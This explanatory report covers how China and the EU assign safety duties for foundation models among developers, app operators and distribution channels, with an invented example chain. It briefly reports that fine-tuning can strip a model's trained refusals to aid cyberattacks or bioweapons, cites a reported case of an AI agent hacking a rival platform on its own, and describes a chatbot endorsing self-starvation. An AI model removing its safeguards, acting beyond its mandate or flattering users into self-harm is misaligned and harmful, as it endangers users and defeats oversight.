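# Regulating AI models, services or distribution channels: where safety duties for foundation models should fall, in China and beyond

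## How a model reaches its users, and who along the way can be made responsible

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other firms can use to build many different products. The company that trains it (the developer) often has no direct contact with the people who use it. A second company may run the app that gives people access to the model, and a third may own the store or download site where they find it. Lawmakers have to decide which of these companies should carry the legal duties for safety, and their answers differ. China's main rules apply to the service offered to the public. The European Union's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, has separate roles for the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system that uses the model, and the organisation that deploys the system.

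Responsibility was much easier to assign with older AI. A bank that wanted software to score loan applications would train a model for that purpose, or buy one from a supplier who knew the purpose, and both the bank and the supplier could foresee roughly what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes two changes since then. The developer's work is now much further removed from the eventual harm, and there are more companies in between, each with a narrower role.

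### One model and the companies around it

Alder, an invented developer, has just finished training a model. It keeps a copy on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets another firm's software send the model a request and get an answer back. It also publishes the weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Birch, a small app company, builds a companion chatbot on the API. Cedar, a tutoring company, downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on school exercises and runs the result on rented servers. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. An app store lists both companies' apps. A model-hosting site carries Alder's weights and a few hundred derivatives, including Cedar's. Most of the derivatives come from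 people Alder has never heard of.

Real chains are more complicated. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) map a chain that also includes cloud companies, suppliers of training data and outside evaluators. They stress that the chain is not linear, since a model may be fine-tuned once, several times or never, and that one firm can have several roles. If Alder launched its own chatbot, it would be both developer and service operator.

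Birch relies on a hosted model, one that stays on its operator's servers, and Cedar on an open-weight model. These are two points on a longer scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven grades of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. Most AI described as "open source" falls short of that last grade, because the developer publishes the weights but not the training data or code. Hosted models that customers can fine-tune through an API are an awkward middle case, because the customer changes the model's behaviour although the weights never leave the developer's servers.

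A developer can also move through these grades in order. When the Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and finally published the full weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, gives this as an example of choosing a release channel to suit the risk. Only the last step cannot be undone, because Alder can close its API overnight but cannot take back weights that other people have already downloaded.

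### Two meanings of "platform"

The word "platform" causes much confusion in this debate, and a proposal to "make platforms responsible" could apply to quite different companies depending on which meaning is used. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, uses "companion chatbot platform" for the service on which a person talks to the chatbot, and places its duties on whoever makes that service available, which in the example is Birch. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), the "platform owners" are the app stores. Tse and colleagues use "platforms" for sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, where people find and download models.

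Birch and Cedar are service providers because each offers a model's output to users through an app. "Deploying platform" means the same thing as "service provider". The app store and the hosting site are distribution channels, which pass on apps or models without building or running the service.

Under the EU's AI Act, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes it, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses a system "under its authority". Birch would thus be the provider of a system, Alder the provider of a model, and a school that adopted Cedar's tutor would be a deployer. Many writers outside the statute, however, use "deployer" for the firm in the middle, meaning Birch or Cedar.

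### What each party knows and what it can change

Alder, the developer, knows what went into the model's training data, how the model did in tests and where it tends to fail, but not what people will do with it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a characteristic blind spot of developers. How much Alder knows about the model's use depends on the route the model took to its users.

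On the API route, Alder keeps considerable powers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to establish what a firm that hosts models can do while they run. Such a firm can tie each request to an authenticated account, keep logs, filter outputs, limit how many requests a customer makes and cut the customer off. These powers have gaps. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but it also offers a zero-retention option. Also, the account Alder sees is Birch's, so Alder learns little from it about the fifteen-year-old using Birch's app.

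These powers disappear when users download the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the company's open-weight models to get round their refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Alder could publish a corrected version of its model, but nobody would have to install it.

Birch, by contrast, can read whole conversations, ask users their age, rewrite the standing instructions it gives the model, ban an account, or withdraw the product. It cannot alter the weights or inspect the training data, and it learns of the model's weaknesses only if Alder discloses them. Reed and colleagues point out that firms in this position are often smaller and less technically able than the developer, even though they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. They can also make the model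 more powerful than the developer's tests suggested. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that when the surrounding software adds a lot to a model's abilities, the firm that builds the system becomes important for managing the most serious risks too.

Cedar has the weights and runs the service, so it has both sets of controls. This gives it more ways to do good, but also to cause accidental damage. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened a model's safety training, so fine-tuning on school exercises could weaken Alder's refusals without anyone at Cedar intending or noticing it.

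Distribution channels have the least information about what a model does in use. An app store can require disclosures before it lists an app and can remove the app later. But many of the problems users complain about can only be diagnosed from prompts, outputs and system logs, and *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* notes that public reviews and replies do not contain these.

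Hosting sites are even more open. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face or ModelScope, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026). Hugging Face scans every upload for malware and leaked passwords and gives known organisations a badge confirming their identity, but neither measure tests what the model will help someone do. A model's author can require people to provide information before downloading it, but this is often only a username and an email address, according to the annotators' instructions in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

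Removal also has limits. *Monet* (2026) studied image models that people had tailored for harmful services, and found that about 12% of those on one archive were still available there after their original sites had banned them. But as Srikumar and colleagues observe, a hosting site that also runs models for its visitors can monitor use much as an app company does, and for that part of its business it is a service provider.

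Nobody in the chain, then, has the whole system in view, and any rule has to work with partial knowledge.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Safeguards are either model-level, meaning part of the weights, or service-level, meaning placed around a hosted model. OpenAI, for instance, built model-level safeguards into its open models by filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and then training the models to refuse a wide range of requests. Service-level safeguards include input and output filters, identity checks, logging and account bans. The distinction roughly follows the one that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes between a model (trained parameters and their architecture) and a system (the model plus an interface and other components), though lawyers and engineers still dispute exactly where the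 model ends.

In the example, Alder's trained refusals are in the copy that answers Birch's users, the copy Cedar downloaded and every derivative on the hosting site, until someone trains them out. Alder's filters and account bans apply only to the API, so Cedar has to build its own, as OpenAI tells firms that run its open models. Alder could publish a filter alongside the weights, and a careful company would welcome it, but anyone with the weights can leave it out.

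The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is not absolute. Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override a hosted model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it through an API. But Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while those outside it can persist, so the host may still have logs, a filter and a way to shut the model off. With downloaded weights, whoever removes the refusals also decides whether any of those outside controls exist.

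### Three kinds of harm

People who disagree about whom to regulate are often picturing different disasters.

One is harmful content, such as when Birch's chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself or an image app produces a sexual picture of a real person. The harm appears in the output, so the company running the service is well placed to catch it, but others can help too. For sexual images made without consent, Srikumar and colleagues list steps at almost every link: the developer can screen its training data, the hosting site can remove models that exist to make such images, the app company can add detection and reporting, and social networks can limit the spread.

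A capable attacker who wants help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon can download Alder's weights, strip out the refusals and run the model on private machines. No service provider is involved, and the hosting site's part ends with the download. Tse and colleagues think that, for the largest models, this danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because tuning and running such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But they add that one skilled team can upload its stripped version for ordinary users to download.

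The remaining kind of harm comes from a model acting on its own. AI agents receive a goal from a person and choose the means themselves, which may include means nobody wanted. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. Such harm can occur before a model has any customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, so a failure could begin inside Alder before Birch or Cedar had touched the model.

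That document treats loss of control and the misuse of open weights as separate problems, and there is good reason to do the same here. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. If they are right, the dispute over downloads is mostly about misuse by attackers, and resolving it would do little about models that misbehave unprompted.

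### Before launch, in operation and after harm

Legal duties also differ in when they apply, and some apply before launch. In China, the provider of a public generative AI service must complete a national procedure called filing (备案), which includes a security assessment, before the service opens. A firm like Birch, whose app calls a model that has already been filed, goes through a lighter local procedure called registration (登记). Pre-launch duties matter most when a release cannot be undone, so the same test matters more before Alder publishes its weights than before it opens its API.

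Other duties last as long as the service operates. California's chatbot law requires operators to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the companion is not human. From July 2027, they will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Alder could not do any of this on Cedar's behalf, because it has no access to Cedar's conversations.

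Liability applies after harm occurs and can reach further along the chain. The California law lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Europe's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault, to makers of defective software and components. Under the directive, a claim over a defect in Birch's app might reach Alder.

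Courts can also hold an app's makers responsible rather than the model's developer. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the makers of a chatbot app of producing obscene material and attributed the fault to the system they had built, not to the underlying model. Bengio and colleagues say it remains unclear who should be responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

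### Four places to put the duty

Some people would regulate the service and place the duties on Birch and Cedar, because the public uses the model there and a company can monitor, filter and stop it. Others would regulate the developer, Alder, because one fix to a model can reach every product that uses it and because some dangers exist before any product does. A third group would regulate the channels, meaning the app store and the hosting site, because a few large intermediaries distribute a great many apps and models. A fourth group would divide the duties so that each company takes on the tasks for which it has the information and the capability. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends this principle to firms all along the chain.

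## The case for regulating the service offered to the public, with China as the main example

People who would regulate the service start with the user. A fifteen-year-old uses Alder's model only through Birch's app, with the name, personality and standing instructions that Birch chose, so any harm the model does her comes through that app. The same model also poses different risks in different services. The lawyers 李 and 徐 (2025) recount in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* that Chinese government portals, telecom operators and universities all adopted models from a single developer, DeepSeek, in 2025. A wrong answer on a government portal may cause someone to lose a benefit, while one from a campus assistant may waste a student's evening. The organisation running each service is better placed than DeepSeek to know which risks it should worry about.

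The operator is also easy to find, since it has to publicize its service to get users. A regulator can write to the operator, inspect its records and order it to stop, even when the developer is in another country. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports the first results of a Chinese campaign against abuses in AI applications, in which the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 products by July 2026. This shows that regulators can reach many services, but it also suggests that thousands of products were breaking the rules.

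Operators can also act quickly. Birch could add a filter within hours, whereas Alder may need weeks to retrain a model and check that it has not become worse at other tasks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of generative AI services, allowed for this difference in a draft rule of April 2023. The draft would have required services to filter out unlawful content when they found it, but given them up to three months to retrain the model so that it would not produce the same content again.

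The last argument for regulating the public service is that it leaves research free. If duties begin only when the public can use a model, a laboratory can train, test, break and discard one without seeking approval. The regulator also does not have to decide in advance which models are large or capable enough to matter. The drawback is that the law covers little of what goes wrong inside the laboratory, and this gap matters most for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

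### One provider where there had been two

China began by placing duties on both the service provider and the "technical supporter", the firm that supplies the technology behind the service. It did so in the *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, in force since January 2023, which regulates "deep synthesis", including generated text, voices, music, images and virtual characters. Under Article 7, the provider has the main responsibility for information security, which includes user registration and the review of algorithms. Both firms must file their algorithms with the authorities if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). In the running example, Birch would be the provider and Alder the technical supporter.

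The rules for generative AI dropped the second role. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Article 5 defined a "provider" as anyone who offered chat or text, image or audio generation, including a firm that only supplied an API for others to generate content. Every provider would "bear responsibility as the producer" of what its product generated.

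The final Interim Measures followed on 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. The CAC had written the draft alone, but six other central regulators joined it in issuing the final text, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). An English version is available as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 22 keeps API suppliers within the definition of a provider. Article 9 gives providers the responsibility of "producers of online information content". This category from Chinese internet law puts Birch in roughly the position of a publisher, so it would be hard for Birch to argue that the software, and not the company, wrote the words.

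Alder and Birch are therefore probably both providers, although the Measures cover services "to the public" and Alder could argue that an API it sells only to other companies is not such a service. The Measures also have no rule for dividing the work between two providers of the same output. Under Article 14, for example, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, stop its transmission and remove it, then correct the fault, for instance by training the model further, and report to the authorities. Birch can do all of this except the training, for which it needs Alder. The sensible reading is that each firm does its own part, perhaps under a contract, but the firms have to work that out themselves. The older distinction between provider and technical supporter at least allowed for two different companies being involved.

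### What the Measures cover, and how the draft changed

Article 2 applies the Measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China for producing text, images, audio, video or other content. They do not apply to companies, universities, industry associations and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

In DigiChina's translation, the draft has a much wider scope than the final rule, covering the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as public services. The Chinese sentence is ambiguous, however, and can also be read as covering only people who develop or use such products to serve the public, which would bring it close to the final rule. The draft had no explicit exemption, so a laboratory's lawyers would have had to rely on the narrower reading.

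段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, distinguish two exemptions in the final article. The research exemption greatly lightens the burden on firms building a model, and the internal-use exemption helps the much larger number of companies that only want to give their own staff an AI tool. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, add that the internal-use exemption opened a market for products not offered to the public. A university that installs DeepSeek's weights for its staff is therefore probably outside the Measures, but a government portal that runs the same weights for citizens is covered.

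The CAC relaxed other parts of the draft as well.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | For public services generally, before they open | For services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization"; no timing stated |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
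| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to increase the same qualities |
| Unlawful output | Filtering, then retraining within three months | Prompt removal, correction and a report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Real identity information | No such rule |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service |

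The rows on accuracy and training data matter most for whether providers can comply. No developer can promise that a language model will produce only true statements, so the draft would have put every provider in breach from the first day. A provider can meet a duty to take effective measures, and a regulator can check whether it did. Not every change favoured industry, since the final text added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

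Although the Measures apply to services, several articles also cover how the model is developed. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models "that have lawful sources", to respect intellectual property and to have a legal basis for any personal information in the data. Article 8 requires them to train the people who label data by hand and to spot-check their work. Article 19 allows inspectors to ask a provider where its training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works. These duties apply to a firm only as a provider, so none of them would apply to Alder if it trained a model but never offered it to the public.

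### Filing, registration and the line between them

Article 17 applies the heavier procedure only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This phrase is broader than it sounds. 李 and 徐 trace it to an earlier regulation whose list includes chat rooms, communication groups, short video, information sharing and mini-programs, and ends with any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions. The provider of a chatbot open to everyone would have trouble showing that it isn't covered.

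*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, describes what such a service has to do. It covers three procedures that firms easily confuse. Algorithm filing comes from older rules on recommendation algorithms and consists mainly of paperwork, including the firm's own assessment of the algorithm's safety. Large-model filing, which is what "filing" usually means, goes through the provincial office to the CAC, which publishes the filing number of each service that completes it. Registration is open to apps that call a filed model directly, "through an API or other means".

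The requirement to file before launch comes more from practice than from the wording of the Measures. Jia and Wang noticed at the time that the word "before" had disappeared from the article on assessments. The algorithm rules cited in Article 17 allow providers to file up to ten working days after a service opens. But the Guangzhou guide calls the model procedure 上线备案, literally "going-online filing", and officials treat it as a step toward launch.

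By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 apps or functions had completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). A CAC notice of March 2026, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), gave totals of 796 and 481 on 28 February. Digital Policy Alert also lists 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April, which bring the totals to 868 and 530. Merits & Tree report that seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones also completed filing in July.

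Registration grew fastest in 2025, from 105 apps to 435, but filings have outnumbered registrations in each batch of 2026. China is unlikely to have 868 separately trained foundation models, so many of these filings are presumably for adapted versions of other firms' models, or for several services from one firm.

That raises the question of when a company that builds on another company's model has to file for itself. In *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a consultant's guide for foreign companies, Sabio (2026) advises that an app that "directly uses" a filed model will probably need only registration. The official definition in the Guangzhou guide also uses direct calling as the test and does not mention fine-tuning or self-hosting. The Interim Measures do not mention registration, and the national safety standard supports both filing and registration but does not specify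 when each applies.

The definition still allows two fairly safe inferences. An app that sends requests to Alder's filed API is calling a filed model, so registration is enough. Once Cedar has fine-tuned the weights, it is running a model that nobody has assessed, so the reason for the lighter procedure no longer applies. It is harder to classify a firm that runs an unmodified copy on its own servers. The model is the same one that passed, and "other means" might be broad enough to include this arrangement, but the filters around the model are now the firm's own. A cautious firm would ask its provincial office before launching.

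### The national standard and its tests

The Measures require a security assessment but do not explain how to do one. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing. The drafting bodies included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national computer emergency team, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so some of the companies subject to assessment helped to write the standard.

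An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values": incitement to subvert the state, threats to national security, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age, region or health. Five are commercial wrongs, such as leaking trade secrets. Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy, and harm to physical or mental health. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling.

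To test a model against this list, the assessor builds sets of questions. The main set must have at least 2,000 questions, with no fewer than 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to only 1,130, so the assessor can choose which risks the remaining questions cover. A second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer.

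A third set, also of at least 500 questions, tests whether the model refuses questions it should answer. The questions cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, all topics that a cautious developer might train its model to avoid. Without this set, a model could pass by refusing everything. All three sets need updating at least once a month.

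| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, on each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refusal rate of at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refusal rate of at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
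| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Providers must also sample each website or dataset before collecting data from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", they may not use that source.

The 90% pass mark for generated content is less demanding than it looks. A model can produce up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The mark is also an average over all the risks, with no minimum for each one, so a model could fail every question on harm to mental health and still pass by doing well on the other risks. That would be a serious weakness for Birch's teenage users. The refusal test is stricter, allowing at most 15 wrong responses in 300, but it only has to cover the political and discrimination risks.

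The standard's content test covers the model's direct output, before any other processing, so Alder cannot get a weak model through the test by filtering what it generates. Filters fall under the standard's separate requirements for the service. Providers must screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. They must also let users keep their conversations out of training data, and the option should be no more than four clicks from the main screen. Providers must assess the model again after an important update.

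The standard even covers models that run on the user's device, like those on the phones that completed filing in July. The device must check generated content against a keyword list and keep safety logs, and the provider must send security updates whenever the device connects to the internet. These rules work because a provider stays in contact with the device, which is not the case when someone downloads bare weights from a hosting site.

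The standard contains little on third-party models. Providers "should" disclose which foundation model they use, but the assessor can treat this as optional. The standard does not require a third-party model to have completed filing. Any pressure to build on a filed model comes from the registration route, which is open only to firms that do so.

### Extra rules for companion chatbots

Regulating services allows different rules for different uses of the same model. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 2 covers services that imitate a human personality and offer the public "continuous emotional interaction". It excludes customer service, office assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction. The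 rules therefore cover Birch's companion but not Cedar's tutor, although both may use the same model from Alder.

Many of the duties would make no sense for a developer. Article 13 requires a provider that finds a user in clear danger of suicide or self-harm to help the user and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses any other companion. Providers must give every user a reminder after each two hours of continuous use, while California requires reminders only for minors. Article 19 requires the service to stop when a user asks to leave, and the chatbot may not try to keep the conversation going.

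Article 22 lists the events that call for a safety assessment and a report to the provincial office:

- the launch of a companion service, or the addition of related functions;
- a major change to the service because of new technology;
- growth to one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- safety risks that might affect national security or the public interest;
- any other circumstance that the authorities specify.

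The provincial office can also demand an assessment at any time. The international law firm Latham & Watkins reads the first item as requiring an assessment before launch. Since launch already triggers an assessment, the user numbers do not exempt small companies. They require a growing company to be assessed again at the point where a fault would affect many more people.

The user thresholds did not change between the December 2025 draft, published by the news site Huanqiu, and the final text. The trigger for risks became narrower and no longer covers threats to the rights of individuals and organisations, or services that simply lack security measures. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, describes a more important retreat. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency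 such as suicidal thoughts, while the final version requires only "necessary" intervention. Concordia thinks companies would have found the original duty difficult to carry out at scale. The protection of children, by contrast, became stricter, and the additions include the ban on virtual partners for minors.

The assessment shows what a regulator can learn from an operator. Under Article 23, it covers the number of users, their ages and time on the service, how the provider recognises people in crisis, and the complaints it has received. Alder could supply almost none of this information. But the assessment also covers how the provider handled the training data, which Birch never saw.

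董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules leave the position of the regulated parties unclear, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That would bring back something like the old distinction between the service provider and its technical supporter.

### Birch takes its chatbot to market

Suppose Birch is based in Guangzhou and wants to launch its companion chatbot in late 2026. The Interim Measures do not apply while only Birch's own staff use the chatbot, so Birch can experiment freely.

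Before opening its app to the public, Birch checks whether Alder's model is on the CAC's published list. If it is, Birch can register the app with the local office. If not, Birch has to persuade Alder to file, go through the full procedure itself for a model whose training data it has never seen, or switch to a listed model, as most small firms would.

Birch also files its algorithm, as Article 26 of the companion rules requires. According to the Guangzhou guide, the main documents are a letter of commitment, an account of how the firm carries out its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. Birch then sends the companion assessment to the provincial office in Guangdong. To answer the questions about training data, Birch asks Alder for a statement and hopes the office will accept it.

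The rules also change the product. Birch must ask users at sign-up for their age and a guardian or emergency contact. It must build a mode for minors with time limits and alerts for parents, and remove the romantic characters for users under 18. It must also label generated content, and the app store will check its assessment and filing before listing the app.

In its third month the app passes 100,000 monthly users, so Birch has to assess it again. Around the same time, its monitoring staff notice that the chatbot agrees with users who describe starving themselves. Birch changes the standing instructions and adds a filter the same day. But the tendency is in Alder's weights, and Birch can only report it to Alder and wait for a fix. Every other app on the same API may have the same fault, and the companion rules don't require Birch to warn their operators.

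A year later Birch decides to save money by downloading Alder's weights and fine-tuning them on its users' conversations. Birch generally needs each user's separate consent under Article 16 to train on sensitive personal information in those conversations. Because it no longer calls a filed model directly, it should also expect to go through filing and the standard's tests in its own name. If fine-tuning has weakened Alder's trained refusals, testing the model on the 300 questions it should refuse may well reveal this before the public notices.

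### Whether filing is a model licence under another name

Critics can fairly object that China does not really regulate services. To complete filing, a firm must show that the model's unfiltered output passes a test and that its training data is clean. The standard also requires the firm to check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The Guangzhou government calls the procedure "large-model filing". Critics can therefore argue that a company that may not launch until officials have accepted its model needs a licence for the model, whatever the law calls the procedure.

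Much of this is right. The assessment does examine the model, and a developer that wants to serve the Chinese public has to train with the 31 risks in mind. Legally, the procedure is a filing, not a permit, and Article 23 of the Measures deals with permits separately. But that distinction would matter little to a company whose filing the CAC had not accepted.

The duty to file begins when someone offers a model to the public, so the objection goes too far when it treats the model itself as the thing that needs permission. Alder can train its model, give it to its own engineers and use it in its own business without filing, even if the model would fail every test in the standard. The duty falls on whoever makes the public offer, so Cedar would have to file for weights that it did not originally train. The penalties also focus on the service. Article 21 of the Measures allows the authorities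 to suspend it, but gives them no power to make a developer delete a model or stop training one. The list of risks also suits the regulation of a public service, since it consists mostly of things that a model should not tell the public. It includes no test of whether the model could carry out a serious cyberattack or escape its operators' control, which somebody designing a licence for powerful models would probably test first.

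The critics' best evidence is the registration route. Birch, like any other company whose app calls Alder's model, gets the lighter procedure only because the model has already been through the heavier one. For these companies, Alder's filing works as an approval of the model, and it spares the authorities from testing the same weights hundreds of times. But the approval exists only because Alder chose to run a public service. If Alder had uploaded its weights to a hosting site and offered no service of its own, the Measures would not clearly have required it to file.

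## The case for regulating the developer

In the EU, Alder would have come under the law just by uploading the weights. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that puts a general-purpose model on a hosting site is the model's "provider", even if it charges nothing and runs no service. Supporters of regulating the developer think this is the right place to start, because a model's most dangerous abilities exist before Birch or Cedar touches it.

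Suppose Alder's new model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. This ability comes with the model, even though Birch has no use for it in a companion chatbot and may never learn of it. Alder can test for it before anyone outside the company has access to the model. If the results are alarming, Alder can retrain the model, delay the release, or offer the model only through an API, but most of these options are gone once the weights are public.

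There are also far fewer developers than services. Epoch AI, a research group, counted at least 201 models above the computing threshold that the EU uses to identify general-purpose models, and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. By contrast, the Chinese campaign described earlier led to action against more than 14,000 AI products. A regulator could hope to know a few hundred models individually, and many fewer are at the frontier.

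The third argument is that a developer's repairs reach more apps than a deployer's. When Birch noticed its chatbot agreeing with users who were starving themselves, it could fix only its own app. If Alder corrects the model behind its API, every app that calls the model gets the correction. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, calls a model a single point of failure because a systematic flaw in it reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. That is a reason both to inspect the model carefully and to keep some checks downstream. The argument is much stronger for hosted models than for downloaded ones, where each user decides whether to install the corrected version.

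The case is weaker for everyday harms. Alder does not know that Birch's user is fifteen, and a frank answer about drug doses may suit a reference app for nurses but not a companion chatbot. The laws that regulate developers therefore reserve their heaviest duties for frontier risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as serious cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

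### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and the European Commission's guidelines explain how the Commission interprets it. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A company first works out whether its model is general-purpose. A model usually counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is about the amount of computing used to train a model with one billion parameters. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with ten times the threshold amount of computing is outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech, because it cannot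 do a wide range of tasks.

The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Selling access through an API counts as placing it on the market, and so does building the model into a chatbot or a mobile app. If Alder uploads its weights to a hosting site, the provider is still Alder, not the site. This applies whether Alder is in Paris, Hangzhou or San Francisco, although a company outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

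Alder could avoid these duties by clearly barring others from using its model in the EU. If Birch then built the model into an app and sold the app in the EU anyway, Birch would become the model's provider. It would have to document training that Alder had carried out, so it would be more sensible for Birch to choose another model.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". These are risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

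Say that Alder's model has 500 billion parameters and that Alder trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is at three times the threshold. Alder has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed it. A company has to reserve the hardware for a run of this size well in advance, so it will usually know before training begins. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%.

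Alder may argue that its model is, exceptionally, not among the most advanced, but it may not claim an exemption on the grounds that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The common objection that training compute is a poor proxy for danger is largely fair. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a frontier AI bill in 2024, points out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Developers also increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations misses.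 The count doesn't measure how many people use the model, or for what, either.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, makes the accounting even harder. Under the Commission's guidelines, the new model's total does not have to include the computing used to train the stronger one. If Alder distilled its large model into a small one, the small model could keep many of the large one's abilities while its total stayed well under 10²⁵.

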